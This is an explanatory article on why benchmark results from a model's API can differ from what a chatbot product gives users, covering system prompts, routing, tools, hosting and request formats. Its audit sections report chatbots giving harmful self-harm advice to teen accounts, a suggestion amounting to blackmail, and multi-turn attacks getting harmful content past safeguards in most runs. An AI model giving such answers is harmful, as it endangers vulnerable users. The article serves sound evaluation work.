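# Testing a language model through its API and testing the product built on it

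## What lies between a model and a product's answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In this field, "model" means only the trained network. Developers use it through an API, or programming interface. Their program sends a request to an endpoint, a named address where a provider serves a model under particular settings, and receives the output. Most people instead use a product, such as the ChatGPT website, in which the model is one component of a complete service.

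Published test results come mostly from the API. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and the usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. A model that answers 180 of 200 questions correctly scores 90%. Researchers have good reasons to use the API, since it is cheaper and faster to query than a chat window and keeps out noise that the window might add. But people using chatbots don't encounter the API, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*.

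### One question, two routes

An example test question is "How many 500 mg paracetamol tablets may a healthy adult take in 24 hours?", and the answer in the scoring key is 8.

In an API test, the evaluator's program sends a short request. The minimal example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* contains a model name, an output length limit, a message and a list of tools. Without the tools, this is close to a bare model, which is a model called through its endpoint with only the evaluator's prompt. The provider's software splits the message into tokens. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and this repeats until the answer ends or reaches the limit. A scoring script then searches the answer for the 8.

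In the chatbot, the same sentence goes into a text box. The service checks which account is signed in and chooses a model. It puts hidden instructions, and perhaps some earlier conversation, before the question. If the model requests a web search, the service fetches pages, adds them to the input and runs the model again. Filters may check the result before the browser displays it. The displayed answer may be a paragraph that mentions four grams a day and suggests asking a pharmacist, but doesn't include the number 8.

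If the API answer is scored as right and the chatbot's as wrong, any of these differences could be the reason. A plain comparison of the two has many confounds, which are differences between test conditions, other than the one being tested, that could explain the difference in results.

### The nine layers

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is an audit in which the APIs outscored the matching chatbots on average. It divides the path from a model to a product's answer into nine layers, and the table uses the same division. The ways to gain or lose points are illustrations, not findings.

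| Layer | What it does | Could raise a score | Could lower a score | What an outsider can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input handling | Turns typed text and files into model input | Sends page images with a PDF's text, so charts survive | Drops a chart embedded in a Word file | API: the developer writes the request. Chatbot: the user sees the text box, not the conversion |
| 2. Account and routing | Picks a model variant by plan, settings and experiment group | Adds reasoning to a hard question | Falls back to a weaker model at a usage limit | Plan and menu choice, yes; hidden experiments, no |
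| 3. History and custom instructions | Adds earlier turns, memories and saved preferences | Supplies a fact the question leaves out | Carries over an assumption from an unrelated chat | Mostly: users can disable memory and open a new chat; API developers choose what to send |
| 4. Hidden system prompt | Puts the provider's instructions before the conversation | Supplies today's date | Demands brevity and cuts the working short | Partly: providers publish some prompts; outsiders cannot remove them |
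| 5. Sampling and reasoning settings | Sets randomness and the amount of working | Allows more steps on a long sum | Spends the token allowance before the final answer | API: some settings. Chatbot: usually a thinking level at most |
| 6. Serving hardware and software | Schedules and runs the computation | Finishes a long answer inside the tester's time limit | Corrupts some outputs through a bug | Neither |
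| 7. Model weights | Supply the learned numbers behind every output | A newer version sits behind the same name | A smaller version sits behind the same name | The name only |
| 8. Tools and search | Fetch documents or run code for the model | Find a current fact | Bring in an outdated page | API: yes. Chatbot: often a switch, not always |
| 9. Output processing and display | Filters, formats and shows the answer | Removes stray text that would confuse scoring | Withholds a correct answer | The finished display; an API response is rawer |

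Input handling matters little for a single typed sentence but a good deal for anything longer. Wang and colleagues had their software type prompts into the chat box because one site turned pasted multi-paragraph text into a file attachment. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the API passes on both the text and the page images of a PDF, but only the text of a Word document. From a spreadsheet, it takes at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, plus a summary written by a model. In ChatGPT, a PDF attached to a chat keeps its charts, but the same PDF saved as a project file may lose them, according to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* lists a single extra space or hidden character among the causes of differing output.

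The user's account and the product's routing determine which model receives a question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, as of December 2026 free accounts receive GPT-5.6 Luna, while eligible paying users can choose GPT-6. A subscriber to the $200 plan who exhausts the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro continues automatically on GPT-5.6 Thinking, so a long benchmark run could begin on one model and end on another. The menu label can also be incomplete. In the Business version, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can add reasoning while "Instant" is still selected, unless someone changes a setting named Higher intelligence.

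The third layer is everything else in the conversation. In an ordinary API request, the model receives only the turns that the developer includes. A chat product assembles that history itself, within a context window (the most tokens a model can take at once). The size of the window can differ between the API and the product. In mid-2026, OpenAI listed a window of 128,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT Enterprise, whereas OpenAI's *Chat Latest* listed 400,000 for the API name that pointed to ChatGPT's current Instant model. A long document could therefore fit in the API's window but not in ChatGPT Enterprise's.

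Software that manages history can also break. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, is a scaffold, which is software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools, prompts and memory. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well. The assistant was forgetful and repetitive for about two weeks, while the API was unaffected.

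The provider also puts a hidden system prompt, a block of instructions, before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt for its current models, the one that some chats use with web search off. Chats with search on use other, unpublished versions, and updates to the prompts do not apply to the API. An evaluator can paste the published text into an API request, but this only approximates the product. The same gap appears in other companies' products. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) discusses Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot whose underlying model was publicly known but whose system prompt was not.

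Even a direct API call can include instructions that the developer didn't write. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API and got the correct date. When he added the system prompt "speak french", he got the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. A benchmark set in a future year would conflict with that date. A developer in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* later posted what looks like a longer default message for GPT-5.2, covering tone and brevity, though that report is unconfirmed. Anthropic documents that its API adds a system prompt whenever a request includes tools. On Claude Opus 5.5 under the default setting, this prompt is 286 tokens long. "Bare model" is therefore best read as a model called with as little added text as the provider allows.

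Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Temperature, written T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If "8" has probability 0.8 and "6" has 0.2 at T = 1, then T = 0.5 squares them to 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.94 and 0.06. Top-p discards the unlikely tail. At 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and draws from those. Reasoning effort is a separate setting that controls how much reasoning the model produces before it answers. A product fixes these values for its users. Claude Code's default effort went from high to medium in March 2026 and back to high in April after complaints, and each change altered only one value that the product sent to the API.

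Developers have lost some of these controls too. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature or top-p, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels from low to max. Nobody can switch off reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. According to the same notes, text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, but may not carry it when a request sets a non-default temperature. An evaluator who compares two temperatures may therefore also be comparing watermarked text with unwatermarked text, which is a confound.

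Nobody outside the provider can inspect the next two layers. The serving stack is the hardware and software that queues requests, groups them into batches and reuses stored computation. It mainly affects speed and cost, but faults on the provider's side can affect both routes, the API and the product, at once. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records a bug that affected some requests to two Claude models between August 26 and September 5 of that year, in an incident that covered both the API and claude.ai. Wang and colleagues submitted each question to both routes within seconds, which helps a little because a change over time is then less likely to affect only one route.

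Providers save successive versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and generally do not reveal which one produced a given chatbot answer. Wang and colleagues matched each chatbot to the closest documented API name and treat the remaining doubt as a central limitation of their audit. The model behind an API name can also change. OpenAI's "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it in August and again in October 2026. Those updates appeared in a public log, but Kirgis and colleagues note that providers make many others without announcing them.

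Tools can cause the largest differences between testing through the API and testing the product. In the API, a tool is available only if the request lists it. The model outputs a structured call, software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. The retrieval layer is the part of the product that finds documents or web pages and adds their text to that input. It can supply facts the model never learned, such as the dose limit for paracetamol. It can also find the benchmark's answer key, in which case the higher score is little evidence of the model's medical knowledge. Users cannot always turn retrieval off in chat products. Wang and colleagues could not disable search in Gemini, so they added a sentence to every Gemini prompt, in both the API and the product, asking the model not to use it.

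Post-processing is anything done to the output after the model generates it, such as parsing, checking, filtering or retrying. ChatGPT can currently mix text with visuals and interactive elements, so a script that expects plain text may miss an answer that appears in another form. Filters can also apply to API requests. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra covers supported requests and can stop a conversation for review.

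### A narrow product: reading medicine labels

Many products, unlike a general chatbot, fix the form of the answer. For example, an app might take a photograph of a medicine box and fill in four fields: drug name, strength, unit and expiry date. It may well call the same endpoint that an evaluator would use, but it adds its own steps before and after the call. The customer sees only the photograph and the finished fields, while the app's developer can log each step in between and switch most of them off.

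The app crops, rotates and sharpens the photograph before the model receives it. Cropping can remove a second box from the frame, but it can also cut off the last digit of the expiry date. The provider may then alter the image again. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075 by 1520 pixels. This takes 39 × 55 = 2,145 visual tokens, which is over the limit, so the image is reduced to 924 by 1307 pixels. Each letter loses about 14% of its width and height, and a decimal point on a medicine label could be lost. The provider's image processing can also have faults. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

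The app also needs the answer to follow a fixed schema, a list of fields with a permitted type for each. A structured output mode makes the model answer in that form. Some systems do this by constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema. This prevents missing units and chatty preambles that the next program can't parse. But if the schema has room for only one strength, the app gets the label wrong on a box of co-codamol with 8 mg of codeine and 500 mg of paracetamol per tablet, even when the model has both figures right.

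Some apps use a general model to transcribe the whole label and an extractor, which is a rule or another model, to pull the fields out of the transcript. A fine-tuned extractor is a model trained further on transcripts paired with the correct fields. It can learn that "EXP 03/27" means March 2027, but it may put the batch number in the expiry field if a foreign label has a layout that wasn't in its training examples. The extractor can therefore raise or lower the app's score without any change to the model that reads the label.

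Validation rules run last. They might check that the expiry date exists in the calendar and that the drug comes in the stated strength, then trigger a retry or leave the field blank if a check fails. A retry can correct a misread 5000 mg to 500 mg, but a rule that uses an old drug list will reject a correct reading of a new product. Measured accuracy also depends on whether blanks are counted. Suppose the model reads 90 labels out of 100 correctly, and the rules blank eight of the wrong readings and two of the right ones. Of the 90 labels that still have an answer, 88 are correct, which is 97.8%. Over all 100 labels, the app's accuracy is 88%, two points lower than the model's without the rules.

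## Deciding whether a result is about the model or the product

Suppose an evaluator sends 200 questions about voting rules to a model's endpoint, and 120 of the answers are correct. Someone could use that 60% to argue that the model can't do better, that it is worse than a rival, that the chatbot built on it misleads voters 40% of the time, or that a voter who has used the chatbot for a year should expect the same rate. Each claim needs its own test, so the evaluator has to choose a claim before deciding what to test.

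### Four claims and their tests

A claim about what a model can do at best depends on elicitation, the effort put into bringing out its abilities through prompts, tools and settings. The evaluator calls the model through its endpoint, tries several prompts, raises the reasoning effort and adds the tools a capable developer would use. A low score from one plain prompt doesn't show that the ability is missing. For example, a model without search can't know that a polling place moved last week, but it may easily find the new address once it can search. A high score under strong elicitation also doesn't carry over to ordinary use. If a model solves a programming task on 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A developer whose automatic tests pick out the working program can get that 97% success rate, but someone who asks once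 has only a 30% chance of getting a working program.

To show that one model is better than another, an evaluator gives both the same questions, tools and token allowance, then makes a paired comparison by analysing the difference in their scores question by question. Scores from two chatbots can't show this, because one may have scored higher thanks to a better search engine. Even a fair comparison may hold only in the setting where it took place. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that rankings of models on certain traits shifted with the deployment context. The rankings changed most in a vlog setting and least in neutral and news settings. An evaluator choosing a model for one app should therefore compare the candidates inside that app.

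A claim about a named product needs a test of that product through its own interface, with the subscription plan and date stated. An API result under the same brand name is not enough. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI listed both fast models and "thinking" models under that name, and said that the API gave direct access to the thinking models. A tester who called GPT-5 through the API could therefore have reached a different model from the one that answered a quick question in ChatGPT.

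The answers a user receives depend on that user's account, so the evaluator needs that account or a sample of accounts with real histories. A new account is a poor substitute. For example, someone who once told a chatbot about a liver disease may get a paracetamol limit below the usual eight tablets. The lower figure may be right for that user, even though it would count as wrong under the scoring key.

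### Context validity

Context validity is how closely the conditions of a test match the conditions that a claim is about. The same API run can therefore have high context validity for a claim about a developer whose program sends short questions to that endpoint, but low context validity for a claim about a teenager using ChatGPT.

Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the setting in which they will be used. For a self-driving car, that means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, which together make up its operational design domain. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on large models, which tests, for example, whether a model will explain how to make a bomb in any setting. A general-purpose model has no operational design domain, and the AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf has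 argued that this makes its risks intractable to evaluate. As a partial solution, *DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025) proposes that some measures, such as robustness and coherence, apply everywhere and that the people deploying a model define the rest for their own setting.

Failures are harder to trace in tests with high context validity than in bare API calls, because an odd answer in a real user's session could come from any of the nine layers.

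### The 2024 election tests

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts. They gave each of five models 26 questions that a voter might ask and rated the 130 answers (Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, 2024). Most raters found the answer inaccurate in 51% of cases, harmful in 40% and incomplete in 38%. Texas bans campaign clothing at polling places, but none of the five models correctly answered that voters can't wear a MAGA hat there.

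The testers had used APIs to query all five models, and Meta's spokesperson said this made the analysis "meaningless". He wrote that Llama 2 was a model for developers. When Meta gave the same prompts to Meta AI, its consumer chatbot, most of the answers directed users to state election authorities. Google also said that its API might perform differently from its chatbot. Anthropic had just announced a pop-up that would send US voters to a nonpartisan website, and confirmed that the pop-up would not appear through the API.

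Meta was right that the test didn't measure Meta AI's error rate. Proof News had said so itself, writing that the chatbot versions might do better or worse. A city commissioner who took part concluded that "the chatbots are not ready for prime time", but nobody in the room had tested the chatbots. OpenAI had promised to send people with voting questions to CanIVote.org. None of GPT-4's answers mentioned the site, but if the promise covered only ChatGPT, answers from the API can't show that OpenAI broke it.

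But "meaningless" goes too far. Developers build on these endpoints, and public chatbots at Perplexity Labs and Poe were using Llama 2 at the time. Meta's guide for developers made them responsible for assessing risks and did not mention elections. A developer who put Llama 2 into a voter-information app and added nothing would have started with roughly the answers that the officials rated. An app with its own search and instructions might do better, and would need its own test. Meta's counter-evidence was also weak. Meta gave no count, and an answer can point to the right website and still get the registration deadline wrong.

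Using APIs was also practical. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* (2024), the testers' software sent each question to all five models at once so that a team could rate the answers side by side. Later election tests have looked at the products voters use. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), for example, checked whether ChatGPT and Google AI reliably sent voters to their state's official election website.

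In a follow-up, Proof News asked Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while Anthropic's chatbot emphatically rejected the idea. On this question, testing only through the API would have made the chatbot look worse than it was. But Proof News asked only a handful of questions and collected few answers from each route, so chance could explain part of the gap, as could a difference in model version.

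Such comparisons are unstable, and they don't always show that one route is safer. When asked about a journalist who is offered a bribe, the API first declined to advise on whether to accept it. After an update, it advised against accepting. The chatbot firmly rejected the bribe, but then suggested offering the corrupt official a chance to resign quietly, which Proof News noted might amount to blackmail.

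### ChatGPT and teenagers

The same objection came up in 2025 over tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. For *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*, researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three fictional teenagers and sent 20 prompts from each, on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, or drugs and alcohol. They then sent all 60 prompts through the API 20 times each and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. The tests on the accounts showed that ChatGPT itself could give a teenager dangerous advice. CCDH also attributes the 53% rate to ChatGPT, but it was measured through the API.

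In October 2025 CCDH reported that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts, compared with 52 of 120 for the older GPT-4o. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API instead of the chatbot, and that the test missed changes to ChatGPT from early October, including an updated model, parental controls and automatic routing of sensitive conversations to safer models.

The objection about the API succeeds against any claim about ChatGPT. *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (MLex, 2025) made such a claim when it summarised the finding as one about GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". The objection is much weaker against the comparison between the two models, provided that CCDH ran both in the same way. But that comparison is small. If the answers are independent, the gap of 9 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from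 about −3 to +22, so chance alone could account for it. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt might narrow the interval.

The objection about timing would also have applied to a test of the product. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) states that the October 3 update cut undesired responses in conversations about distress by 65–80%. If so, results from September would have been out of date by mid-October whether CCDH had tested the API or the product, though they would still have described what people received in September.

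Saying that a product has more safeguards than the API doesn't show how well they work, and companies that raise this objection seldom publish a rate of their own. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to measure the difference by running multi-turn attacks through both the API and the app. Gemini produced the harmful content in 62% of runs through the API and 67% in the app, so the objection would have failed for Gemini. ChatGPT's rate fell from 62% through the API to 38% in the app, but the app was mostly serving a smaller model than the one they had called through the API, so they could not tell whether the added safeguards or the change of model caused the drop. A parent who wants to know how ChatGPT behaved can still use the 38% figure, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to copy ChatGPT's safeguards.

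Testing the product doesn't always settle the question either. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that receives some funding from OpenAI, put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT on teenagers' and other accounts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode in August 2026. The group's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's account and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no parent received an alert. In weeks of other testing, two long-used accounts produced a total of four alerts.

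ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported OpenAI's objection that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Accounts apparently have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, a requirement that OpenAI added to its help page after seeing a draft of the findings. Tests on newly linked accounts therefore don't show that the alerts fail in general. But the product still fails on the day a parent sets it up, when the parent would reasonably assume that the alerts are on. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and still produced no alerts.

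CCDH returned to the subject in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, also reports that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a simulated child was in crisis. The notification result must have come from linked accounts in the product, because an API request isn't linked to a parent's account.

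### What 800 users received

The most direct evidence on users with chat histories comes from *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025). The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, in equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers then sent the same prompts repeatedly through the API, at temperature 1, to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models the participants had used.

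Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and haircuts. Users' own sessions gave more varied answers than the API on all nine, by all three of the study's measures of variety. When the prompt asked for companies, the API recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in users' sessions.

Of the other four prompts, two came from MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge, and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgement. On one of the medical questions from MMLU, the answers users received included all four choices. But Wang, Ho and Koyejo had deliberately picked questions on which the API's answers already varied. Results from four such questions can show that users sometimes see answers that API testing misses, but not how much accuracy falls across a whole benchmark.

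It is also uncertain how much of the difference comes from personal history, because the product's other layers could account for some of it and the study had no group of new accounts. Adding new accounts in the same chatbots as a third condition would separate the two. Comparing the API with new accounts would show the effect of the product, and comparing new accounts with old ones would show the effect of everything the user brings.

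Wang, Ho and Koyejo came closer to isolating the effect of history by using simulated users, or "sock puppets". They sent 514 MMLU questions through the API for ten of these users, adding either an earlier conversation or a short personal profile to the input. Scores varied more between the users than between repeated ordinary runs, which had no history. Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any ordinary run. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one user with a conversation history an answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs. Ten more ordinary runs would also have produced some new answers, but the article doesn't report how many.

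The study concludes that personalisation could completely reorder model rankings. The spread in scores among its simulated users was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on one public leaderboard, where only 0.6 points separated the top two. However, the order would change only if personal history lowered some models' scores more than others. A two-point drop for every model would leave the ranking the same. The study gives a good reason to look for such a difference, but it tests only two models.

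Simulated users also need to be checked against real ones. In the field study, simulated users with profiles produced even more varied recommendations than real users did. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) studied research tools that tailor their reports to the reader, and tested whether four language models could predict which outputs real users had disliked. None did better than always guessing the more common answer.

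### Is safety a property of the model?

The companies' objection rests on a more general argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make in a stronger form in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it, and the harm lies in the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To refuse every phishing email, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Whether an output is safe therefore depends on where it goes and who uses it, and the main defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, for example in email scanners.

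The essay is mostly about misuse, and it allows exceptions. Some content, such as sexual material involving children, is harmful however it is used. The essay also accepts that studying models makes sense where the danger is people relying on wrong legal or medical answers, and it cites the AI Democracy Projects' election test as an example. It therefore supports Meta less than it might seem to.

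O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Testing the bare model also has practical advantages. If 1,000 apps use one endpoint, no evaluator can test them all, but one good test of the endpoint gives all 1,000 developers a starting point. Products also change often, as ChatGPT did in October 2025, while a result for a fixed version of a model stays true of that version. Steel and colleagues write that every app inherits the baseline safety of its model, but also that the law should regulate the deployed product. "Inherits" is a little strong, since a developer's prompts and tools can weaken a model's refusals as well as add to them.

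Much of the disagreement depends on whether the harm is visible in the text that the model reads and writes. A false voting deadline is wrong in any app, and a model that helps a self-described 13-year-old write a suicide note has failed even though it had all the information it needed. Tests of the model alone can find both failures, and a product without safeguards against them will probably have them too. Only a test of the wider system can find a missing parental alert, or the harm from an email that is harmless until someone attaches a fake login page.

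## Recording the model version and serving route

Evaluators need to record which model answered and how the request reached it, whether their claim is about the model or the product. "We tested DeepSeek-V3 through an API" leaves out details that can each change a score: the exact version, the company that ran it, the precision of its weights, the limit on output length and the format of the request.

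### What a model name leaves open

Some model names are aliases, like OpenAI's "chat-latest", which the provider can point at a new model at any time. A dated name should stay with one version, and often does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06 on OpenAI's API from June to December 2025 and detected no change. But a provider can redirect a name even if it includes a version number. In January 2026 Together AI, which runs other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together announced this in its changelog, but a test script that used the old name could have kept running without an error.

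Any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) counted 23 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025. Their prices were often similar, but they differed in speed, context length, supported request formats and error reporting. OpenRouter, a routing service, gives developers one account and one name per model, then forwards each request to one of several hosts. Unless the evaluator fixes the host, one benchmark run can mix answers from several hosts, and the average score may not match the score of any one of them.

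Hosts also save money by compressing the weights (quantization). A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter but only 70 GB at 8 bits. The rounding slightly changes the model's output probabilities, and estimates vary on how much this reduces accuracy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found almost no loss for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Its 8-bit version scored 77.8% on MMLU, against 78.2% for the original, and both scored 35.6% on a mathematics benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score fell from 20.4% to 15.2%.

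*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) reports a larger loss for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Six endpoints sold as 8-bit or "Turbo" versions averaged 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than 13 endpoints running at 16 bits. This figure is uncertain because the paper gives the widest gap between endpoints as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another, and the competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three questions. Answer length may explain part of the disagreement. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, checks outside hosts with AIME because long outputs reveal compression damage that short benchmarks miss. Each token depends on the ones before it, so small errors have more chances to affect the answer in a long solution.

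The least traceable route is an unofficial reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 research papers that had used such services. They fingerprinted 24 endpoints from three resellers by comparing their answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and 11 failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on MedQA, a medical benchmark, through Google's own API but only about 37% through the resellers. The drop could come from a substituted model or an unreliable service, and in either case the 37% doesn't measure Gemini 2.5 Flash's own accuracy.

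### The same questions sent to different hosts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested how much the host affects a model's benchmark score. It ran several open models, including gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and changed only the host. Epoch averaged four runs for each combination of model and host. It retried a failed call up to three times and counted the question as wrong if the call still failed.

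Scores differed between hosts for every model, and many of the errors were unrelated to the model's knowledge of science. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or unfinished replies before reaching the token limit, or accepted a high limit and then applied a lower one. gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this benchmark, so Epoch had to drop the hosts that allowed fewer. Occasionally, a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of tokens.

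When Epoch accessed gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Someone who tested only that route could have wrongly concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help gpt-oss with science questions.

Epoch's scoring rule suits a comparison of hosts, because a user who gets no reply has no answer, but it doesn't suit a claim about the model. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 72% if the host fails on 10% of them. Epoch normally makes sure that no errors remain before it publishes its own benchmark results. It found that hosts served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so results from a model's first weeks are especially likely to include hosting faults.

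Epoch also varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. Six points is about 12 of the 198 questions. At 77% accuracy, the standard error of one run is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±6 points. The check therefore can't rule out that the prompt changes the score by a few points. For the same reason, a three-point gap between two hosts after one run each is very weak evidence that one is worse.

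### Request formats that lose information

The request format can change a score even when the model and host stay the same. When a reasoning model uses tools, the developer's software has to send the earlier turns back with each tool result. OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions format has no standard way to include the model's earlier reasoning, so the model receives its previous tool calls without the reasoning that led to them.

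MiniMax (2025), the Chinese developer of the M2 model, compared M2's scores with its earlier reasoning kept and with it dropped. On τ²-bench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a simulated user, M2 scored 87 with the reasoning and 64 without it. Epoch presents this 23-point gap as a difference between MiniMax's own API and Chat Completions, but the API format matters only because it can cause the reasoning to be dropped. The gap was 12.6 points on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. MiniMax was promoting its own API and doesn't report how many runs it made, so the exact sizes of the gaps are less certain than their direction.

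An evaluator needs to check the messages that the software sends, because the name of the format doesn't show whether they include the model's reasoning. Anthropic's format can carry reasoning, but MiniMax found that many applications using that format left it out. MiniMax has also added a field for reasoning to its version of Chat Completions. OpenAI's newer Responses format carries reasoning too, according to a MiniMax engineer whom Willison quotes. Epoch notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using Responses.

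### Detecting a changed or substituted model

Asking a model for its name is a poor check. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually give their family and developer but not their size or precision, and a hidden instruction often made other models identify themselves as Llama. Statistical tests of the outputs work better. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called B3IT, which uses only the first word of each reply to test whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date.

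B3IT relies on prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are tied. At a low temperature, even a slight lead decides the outcome almost every time. Suppose the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 at T = 1. At T = 0.01 the ratio is (0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55 to 1, so the first token appears 98% of the time. Near zero, only a tie still produces both tokens. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. Exact ties should be very rare, but rounding and small variations in the computation make them common enough to find. The test has four steps:

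1. Send a large number of one-token prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keep five that gave more than one first word.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each word appears.
3. Send each prompt three more times every day.
4. For each prompt, add up the differences between the old and new shares of each word, ignoring minus signs, and halve the total. Then average over the five prompts.

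If a prompt first gave "The" and "A" equally often and now gives only "The", the differences are 0.5 and 0.5, so the result is 0.5. With an unchanged model, three replies to such a prompt would all be identical a quarter of the time by chance. This would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also required a shift to last at least four days. Over 23 days they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints, and one of the changes matched Together's redirect of the Mistral model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

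B3IT can't show what changed, since new weights, new serving software and a new system prompt can all break a tie. It also can't show whether the endpoint served the right model on the first day, or whether a change affects accuracy on a particular benchmark. It can miss a change that appears only later in an answer, such as a change in length. Some endpoints yielded no usable prompts, and others hid the start of the model's reasoning. The test also needs a temperature at or near zero, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't support.

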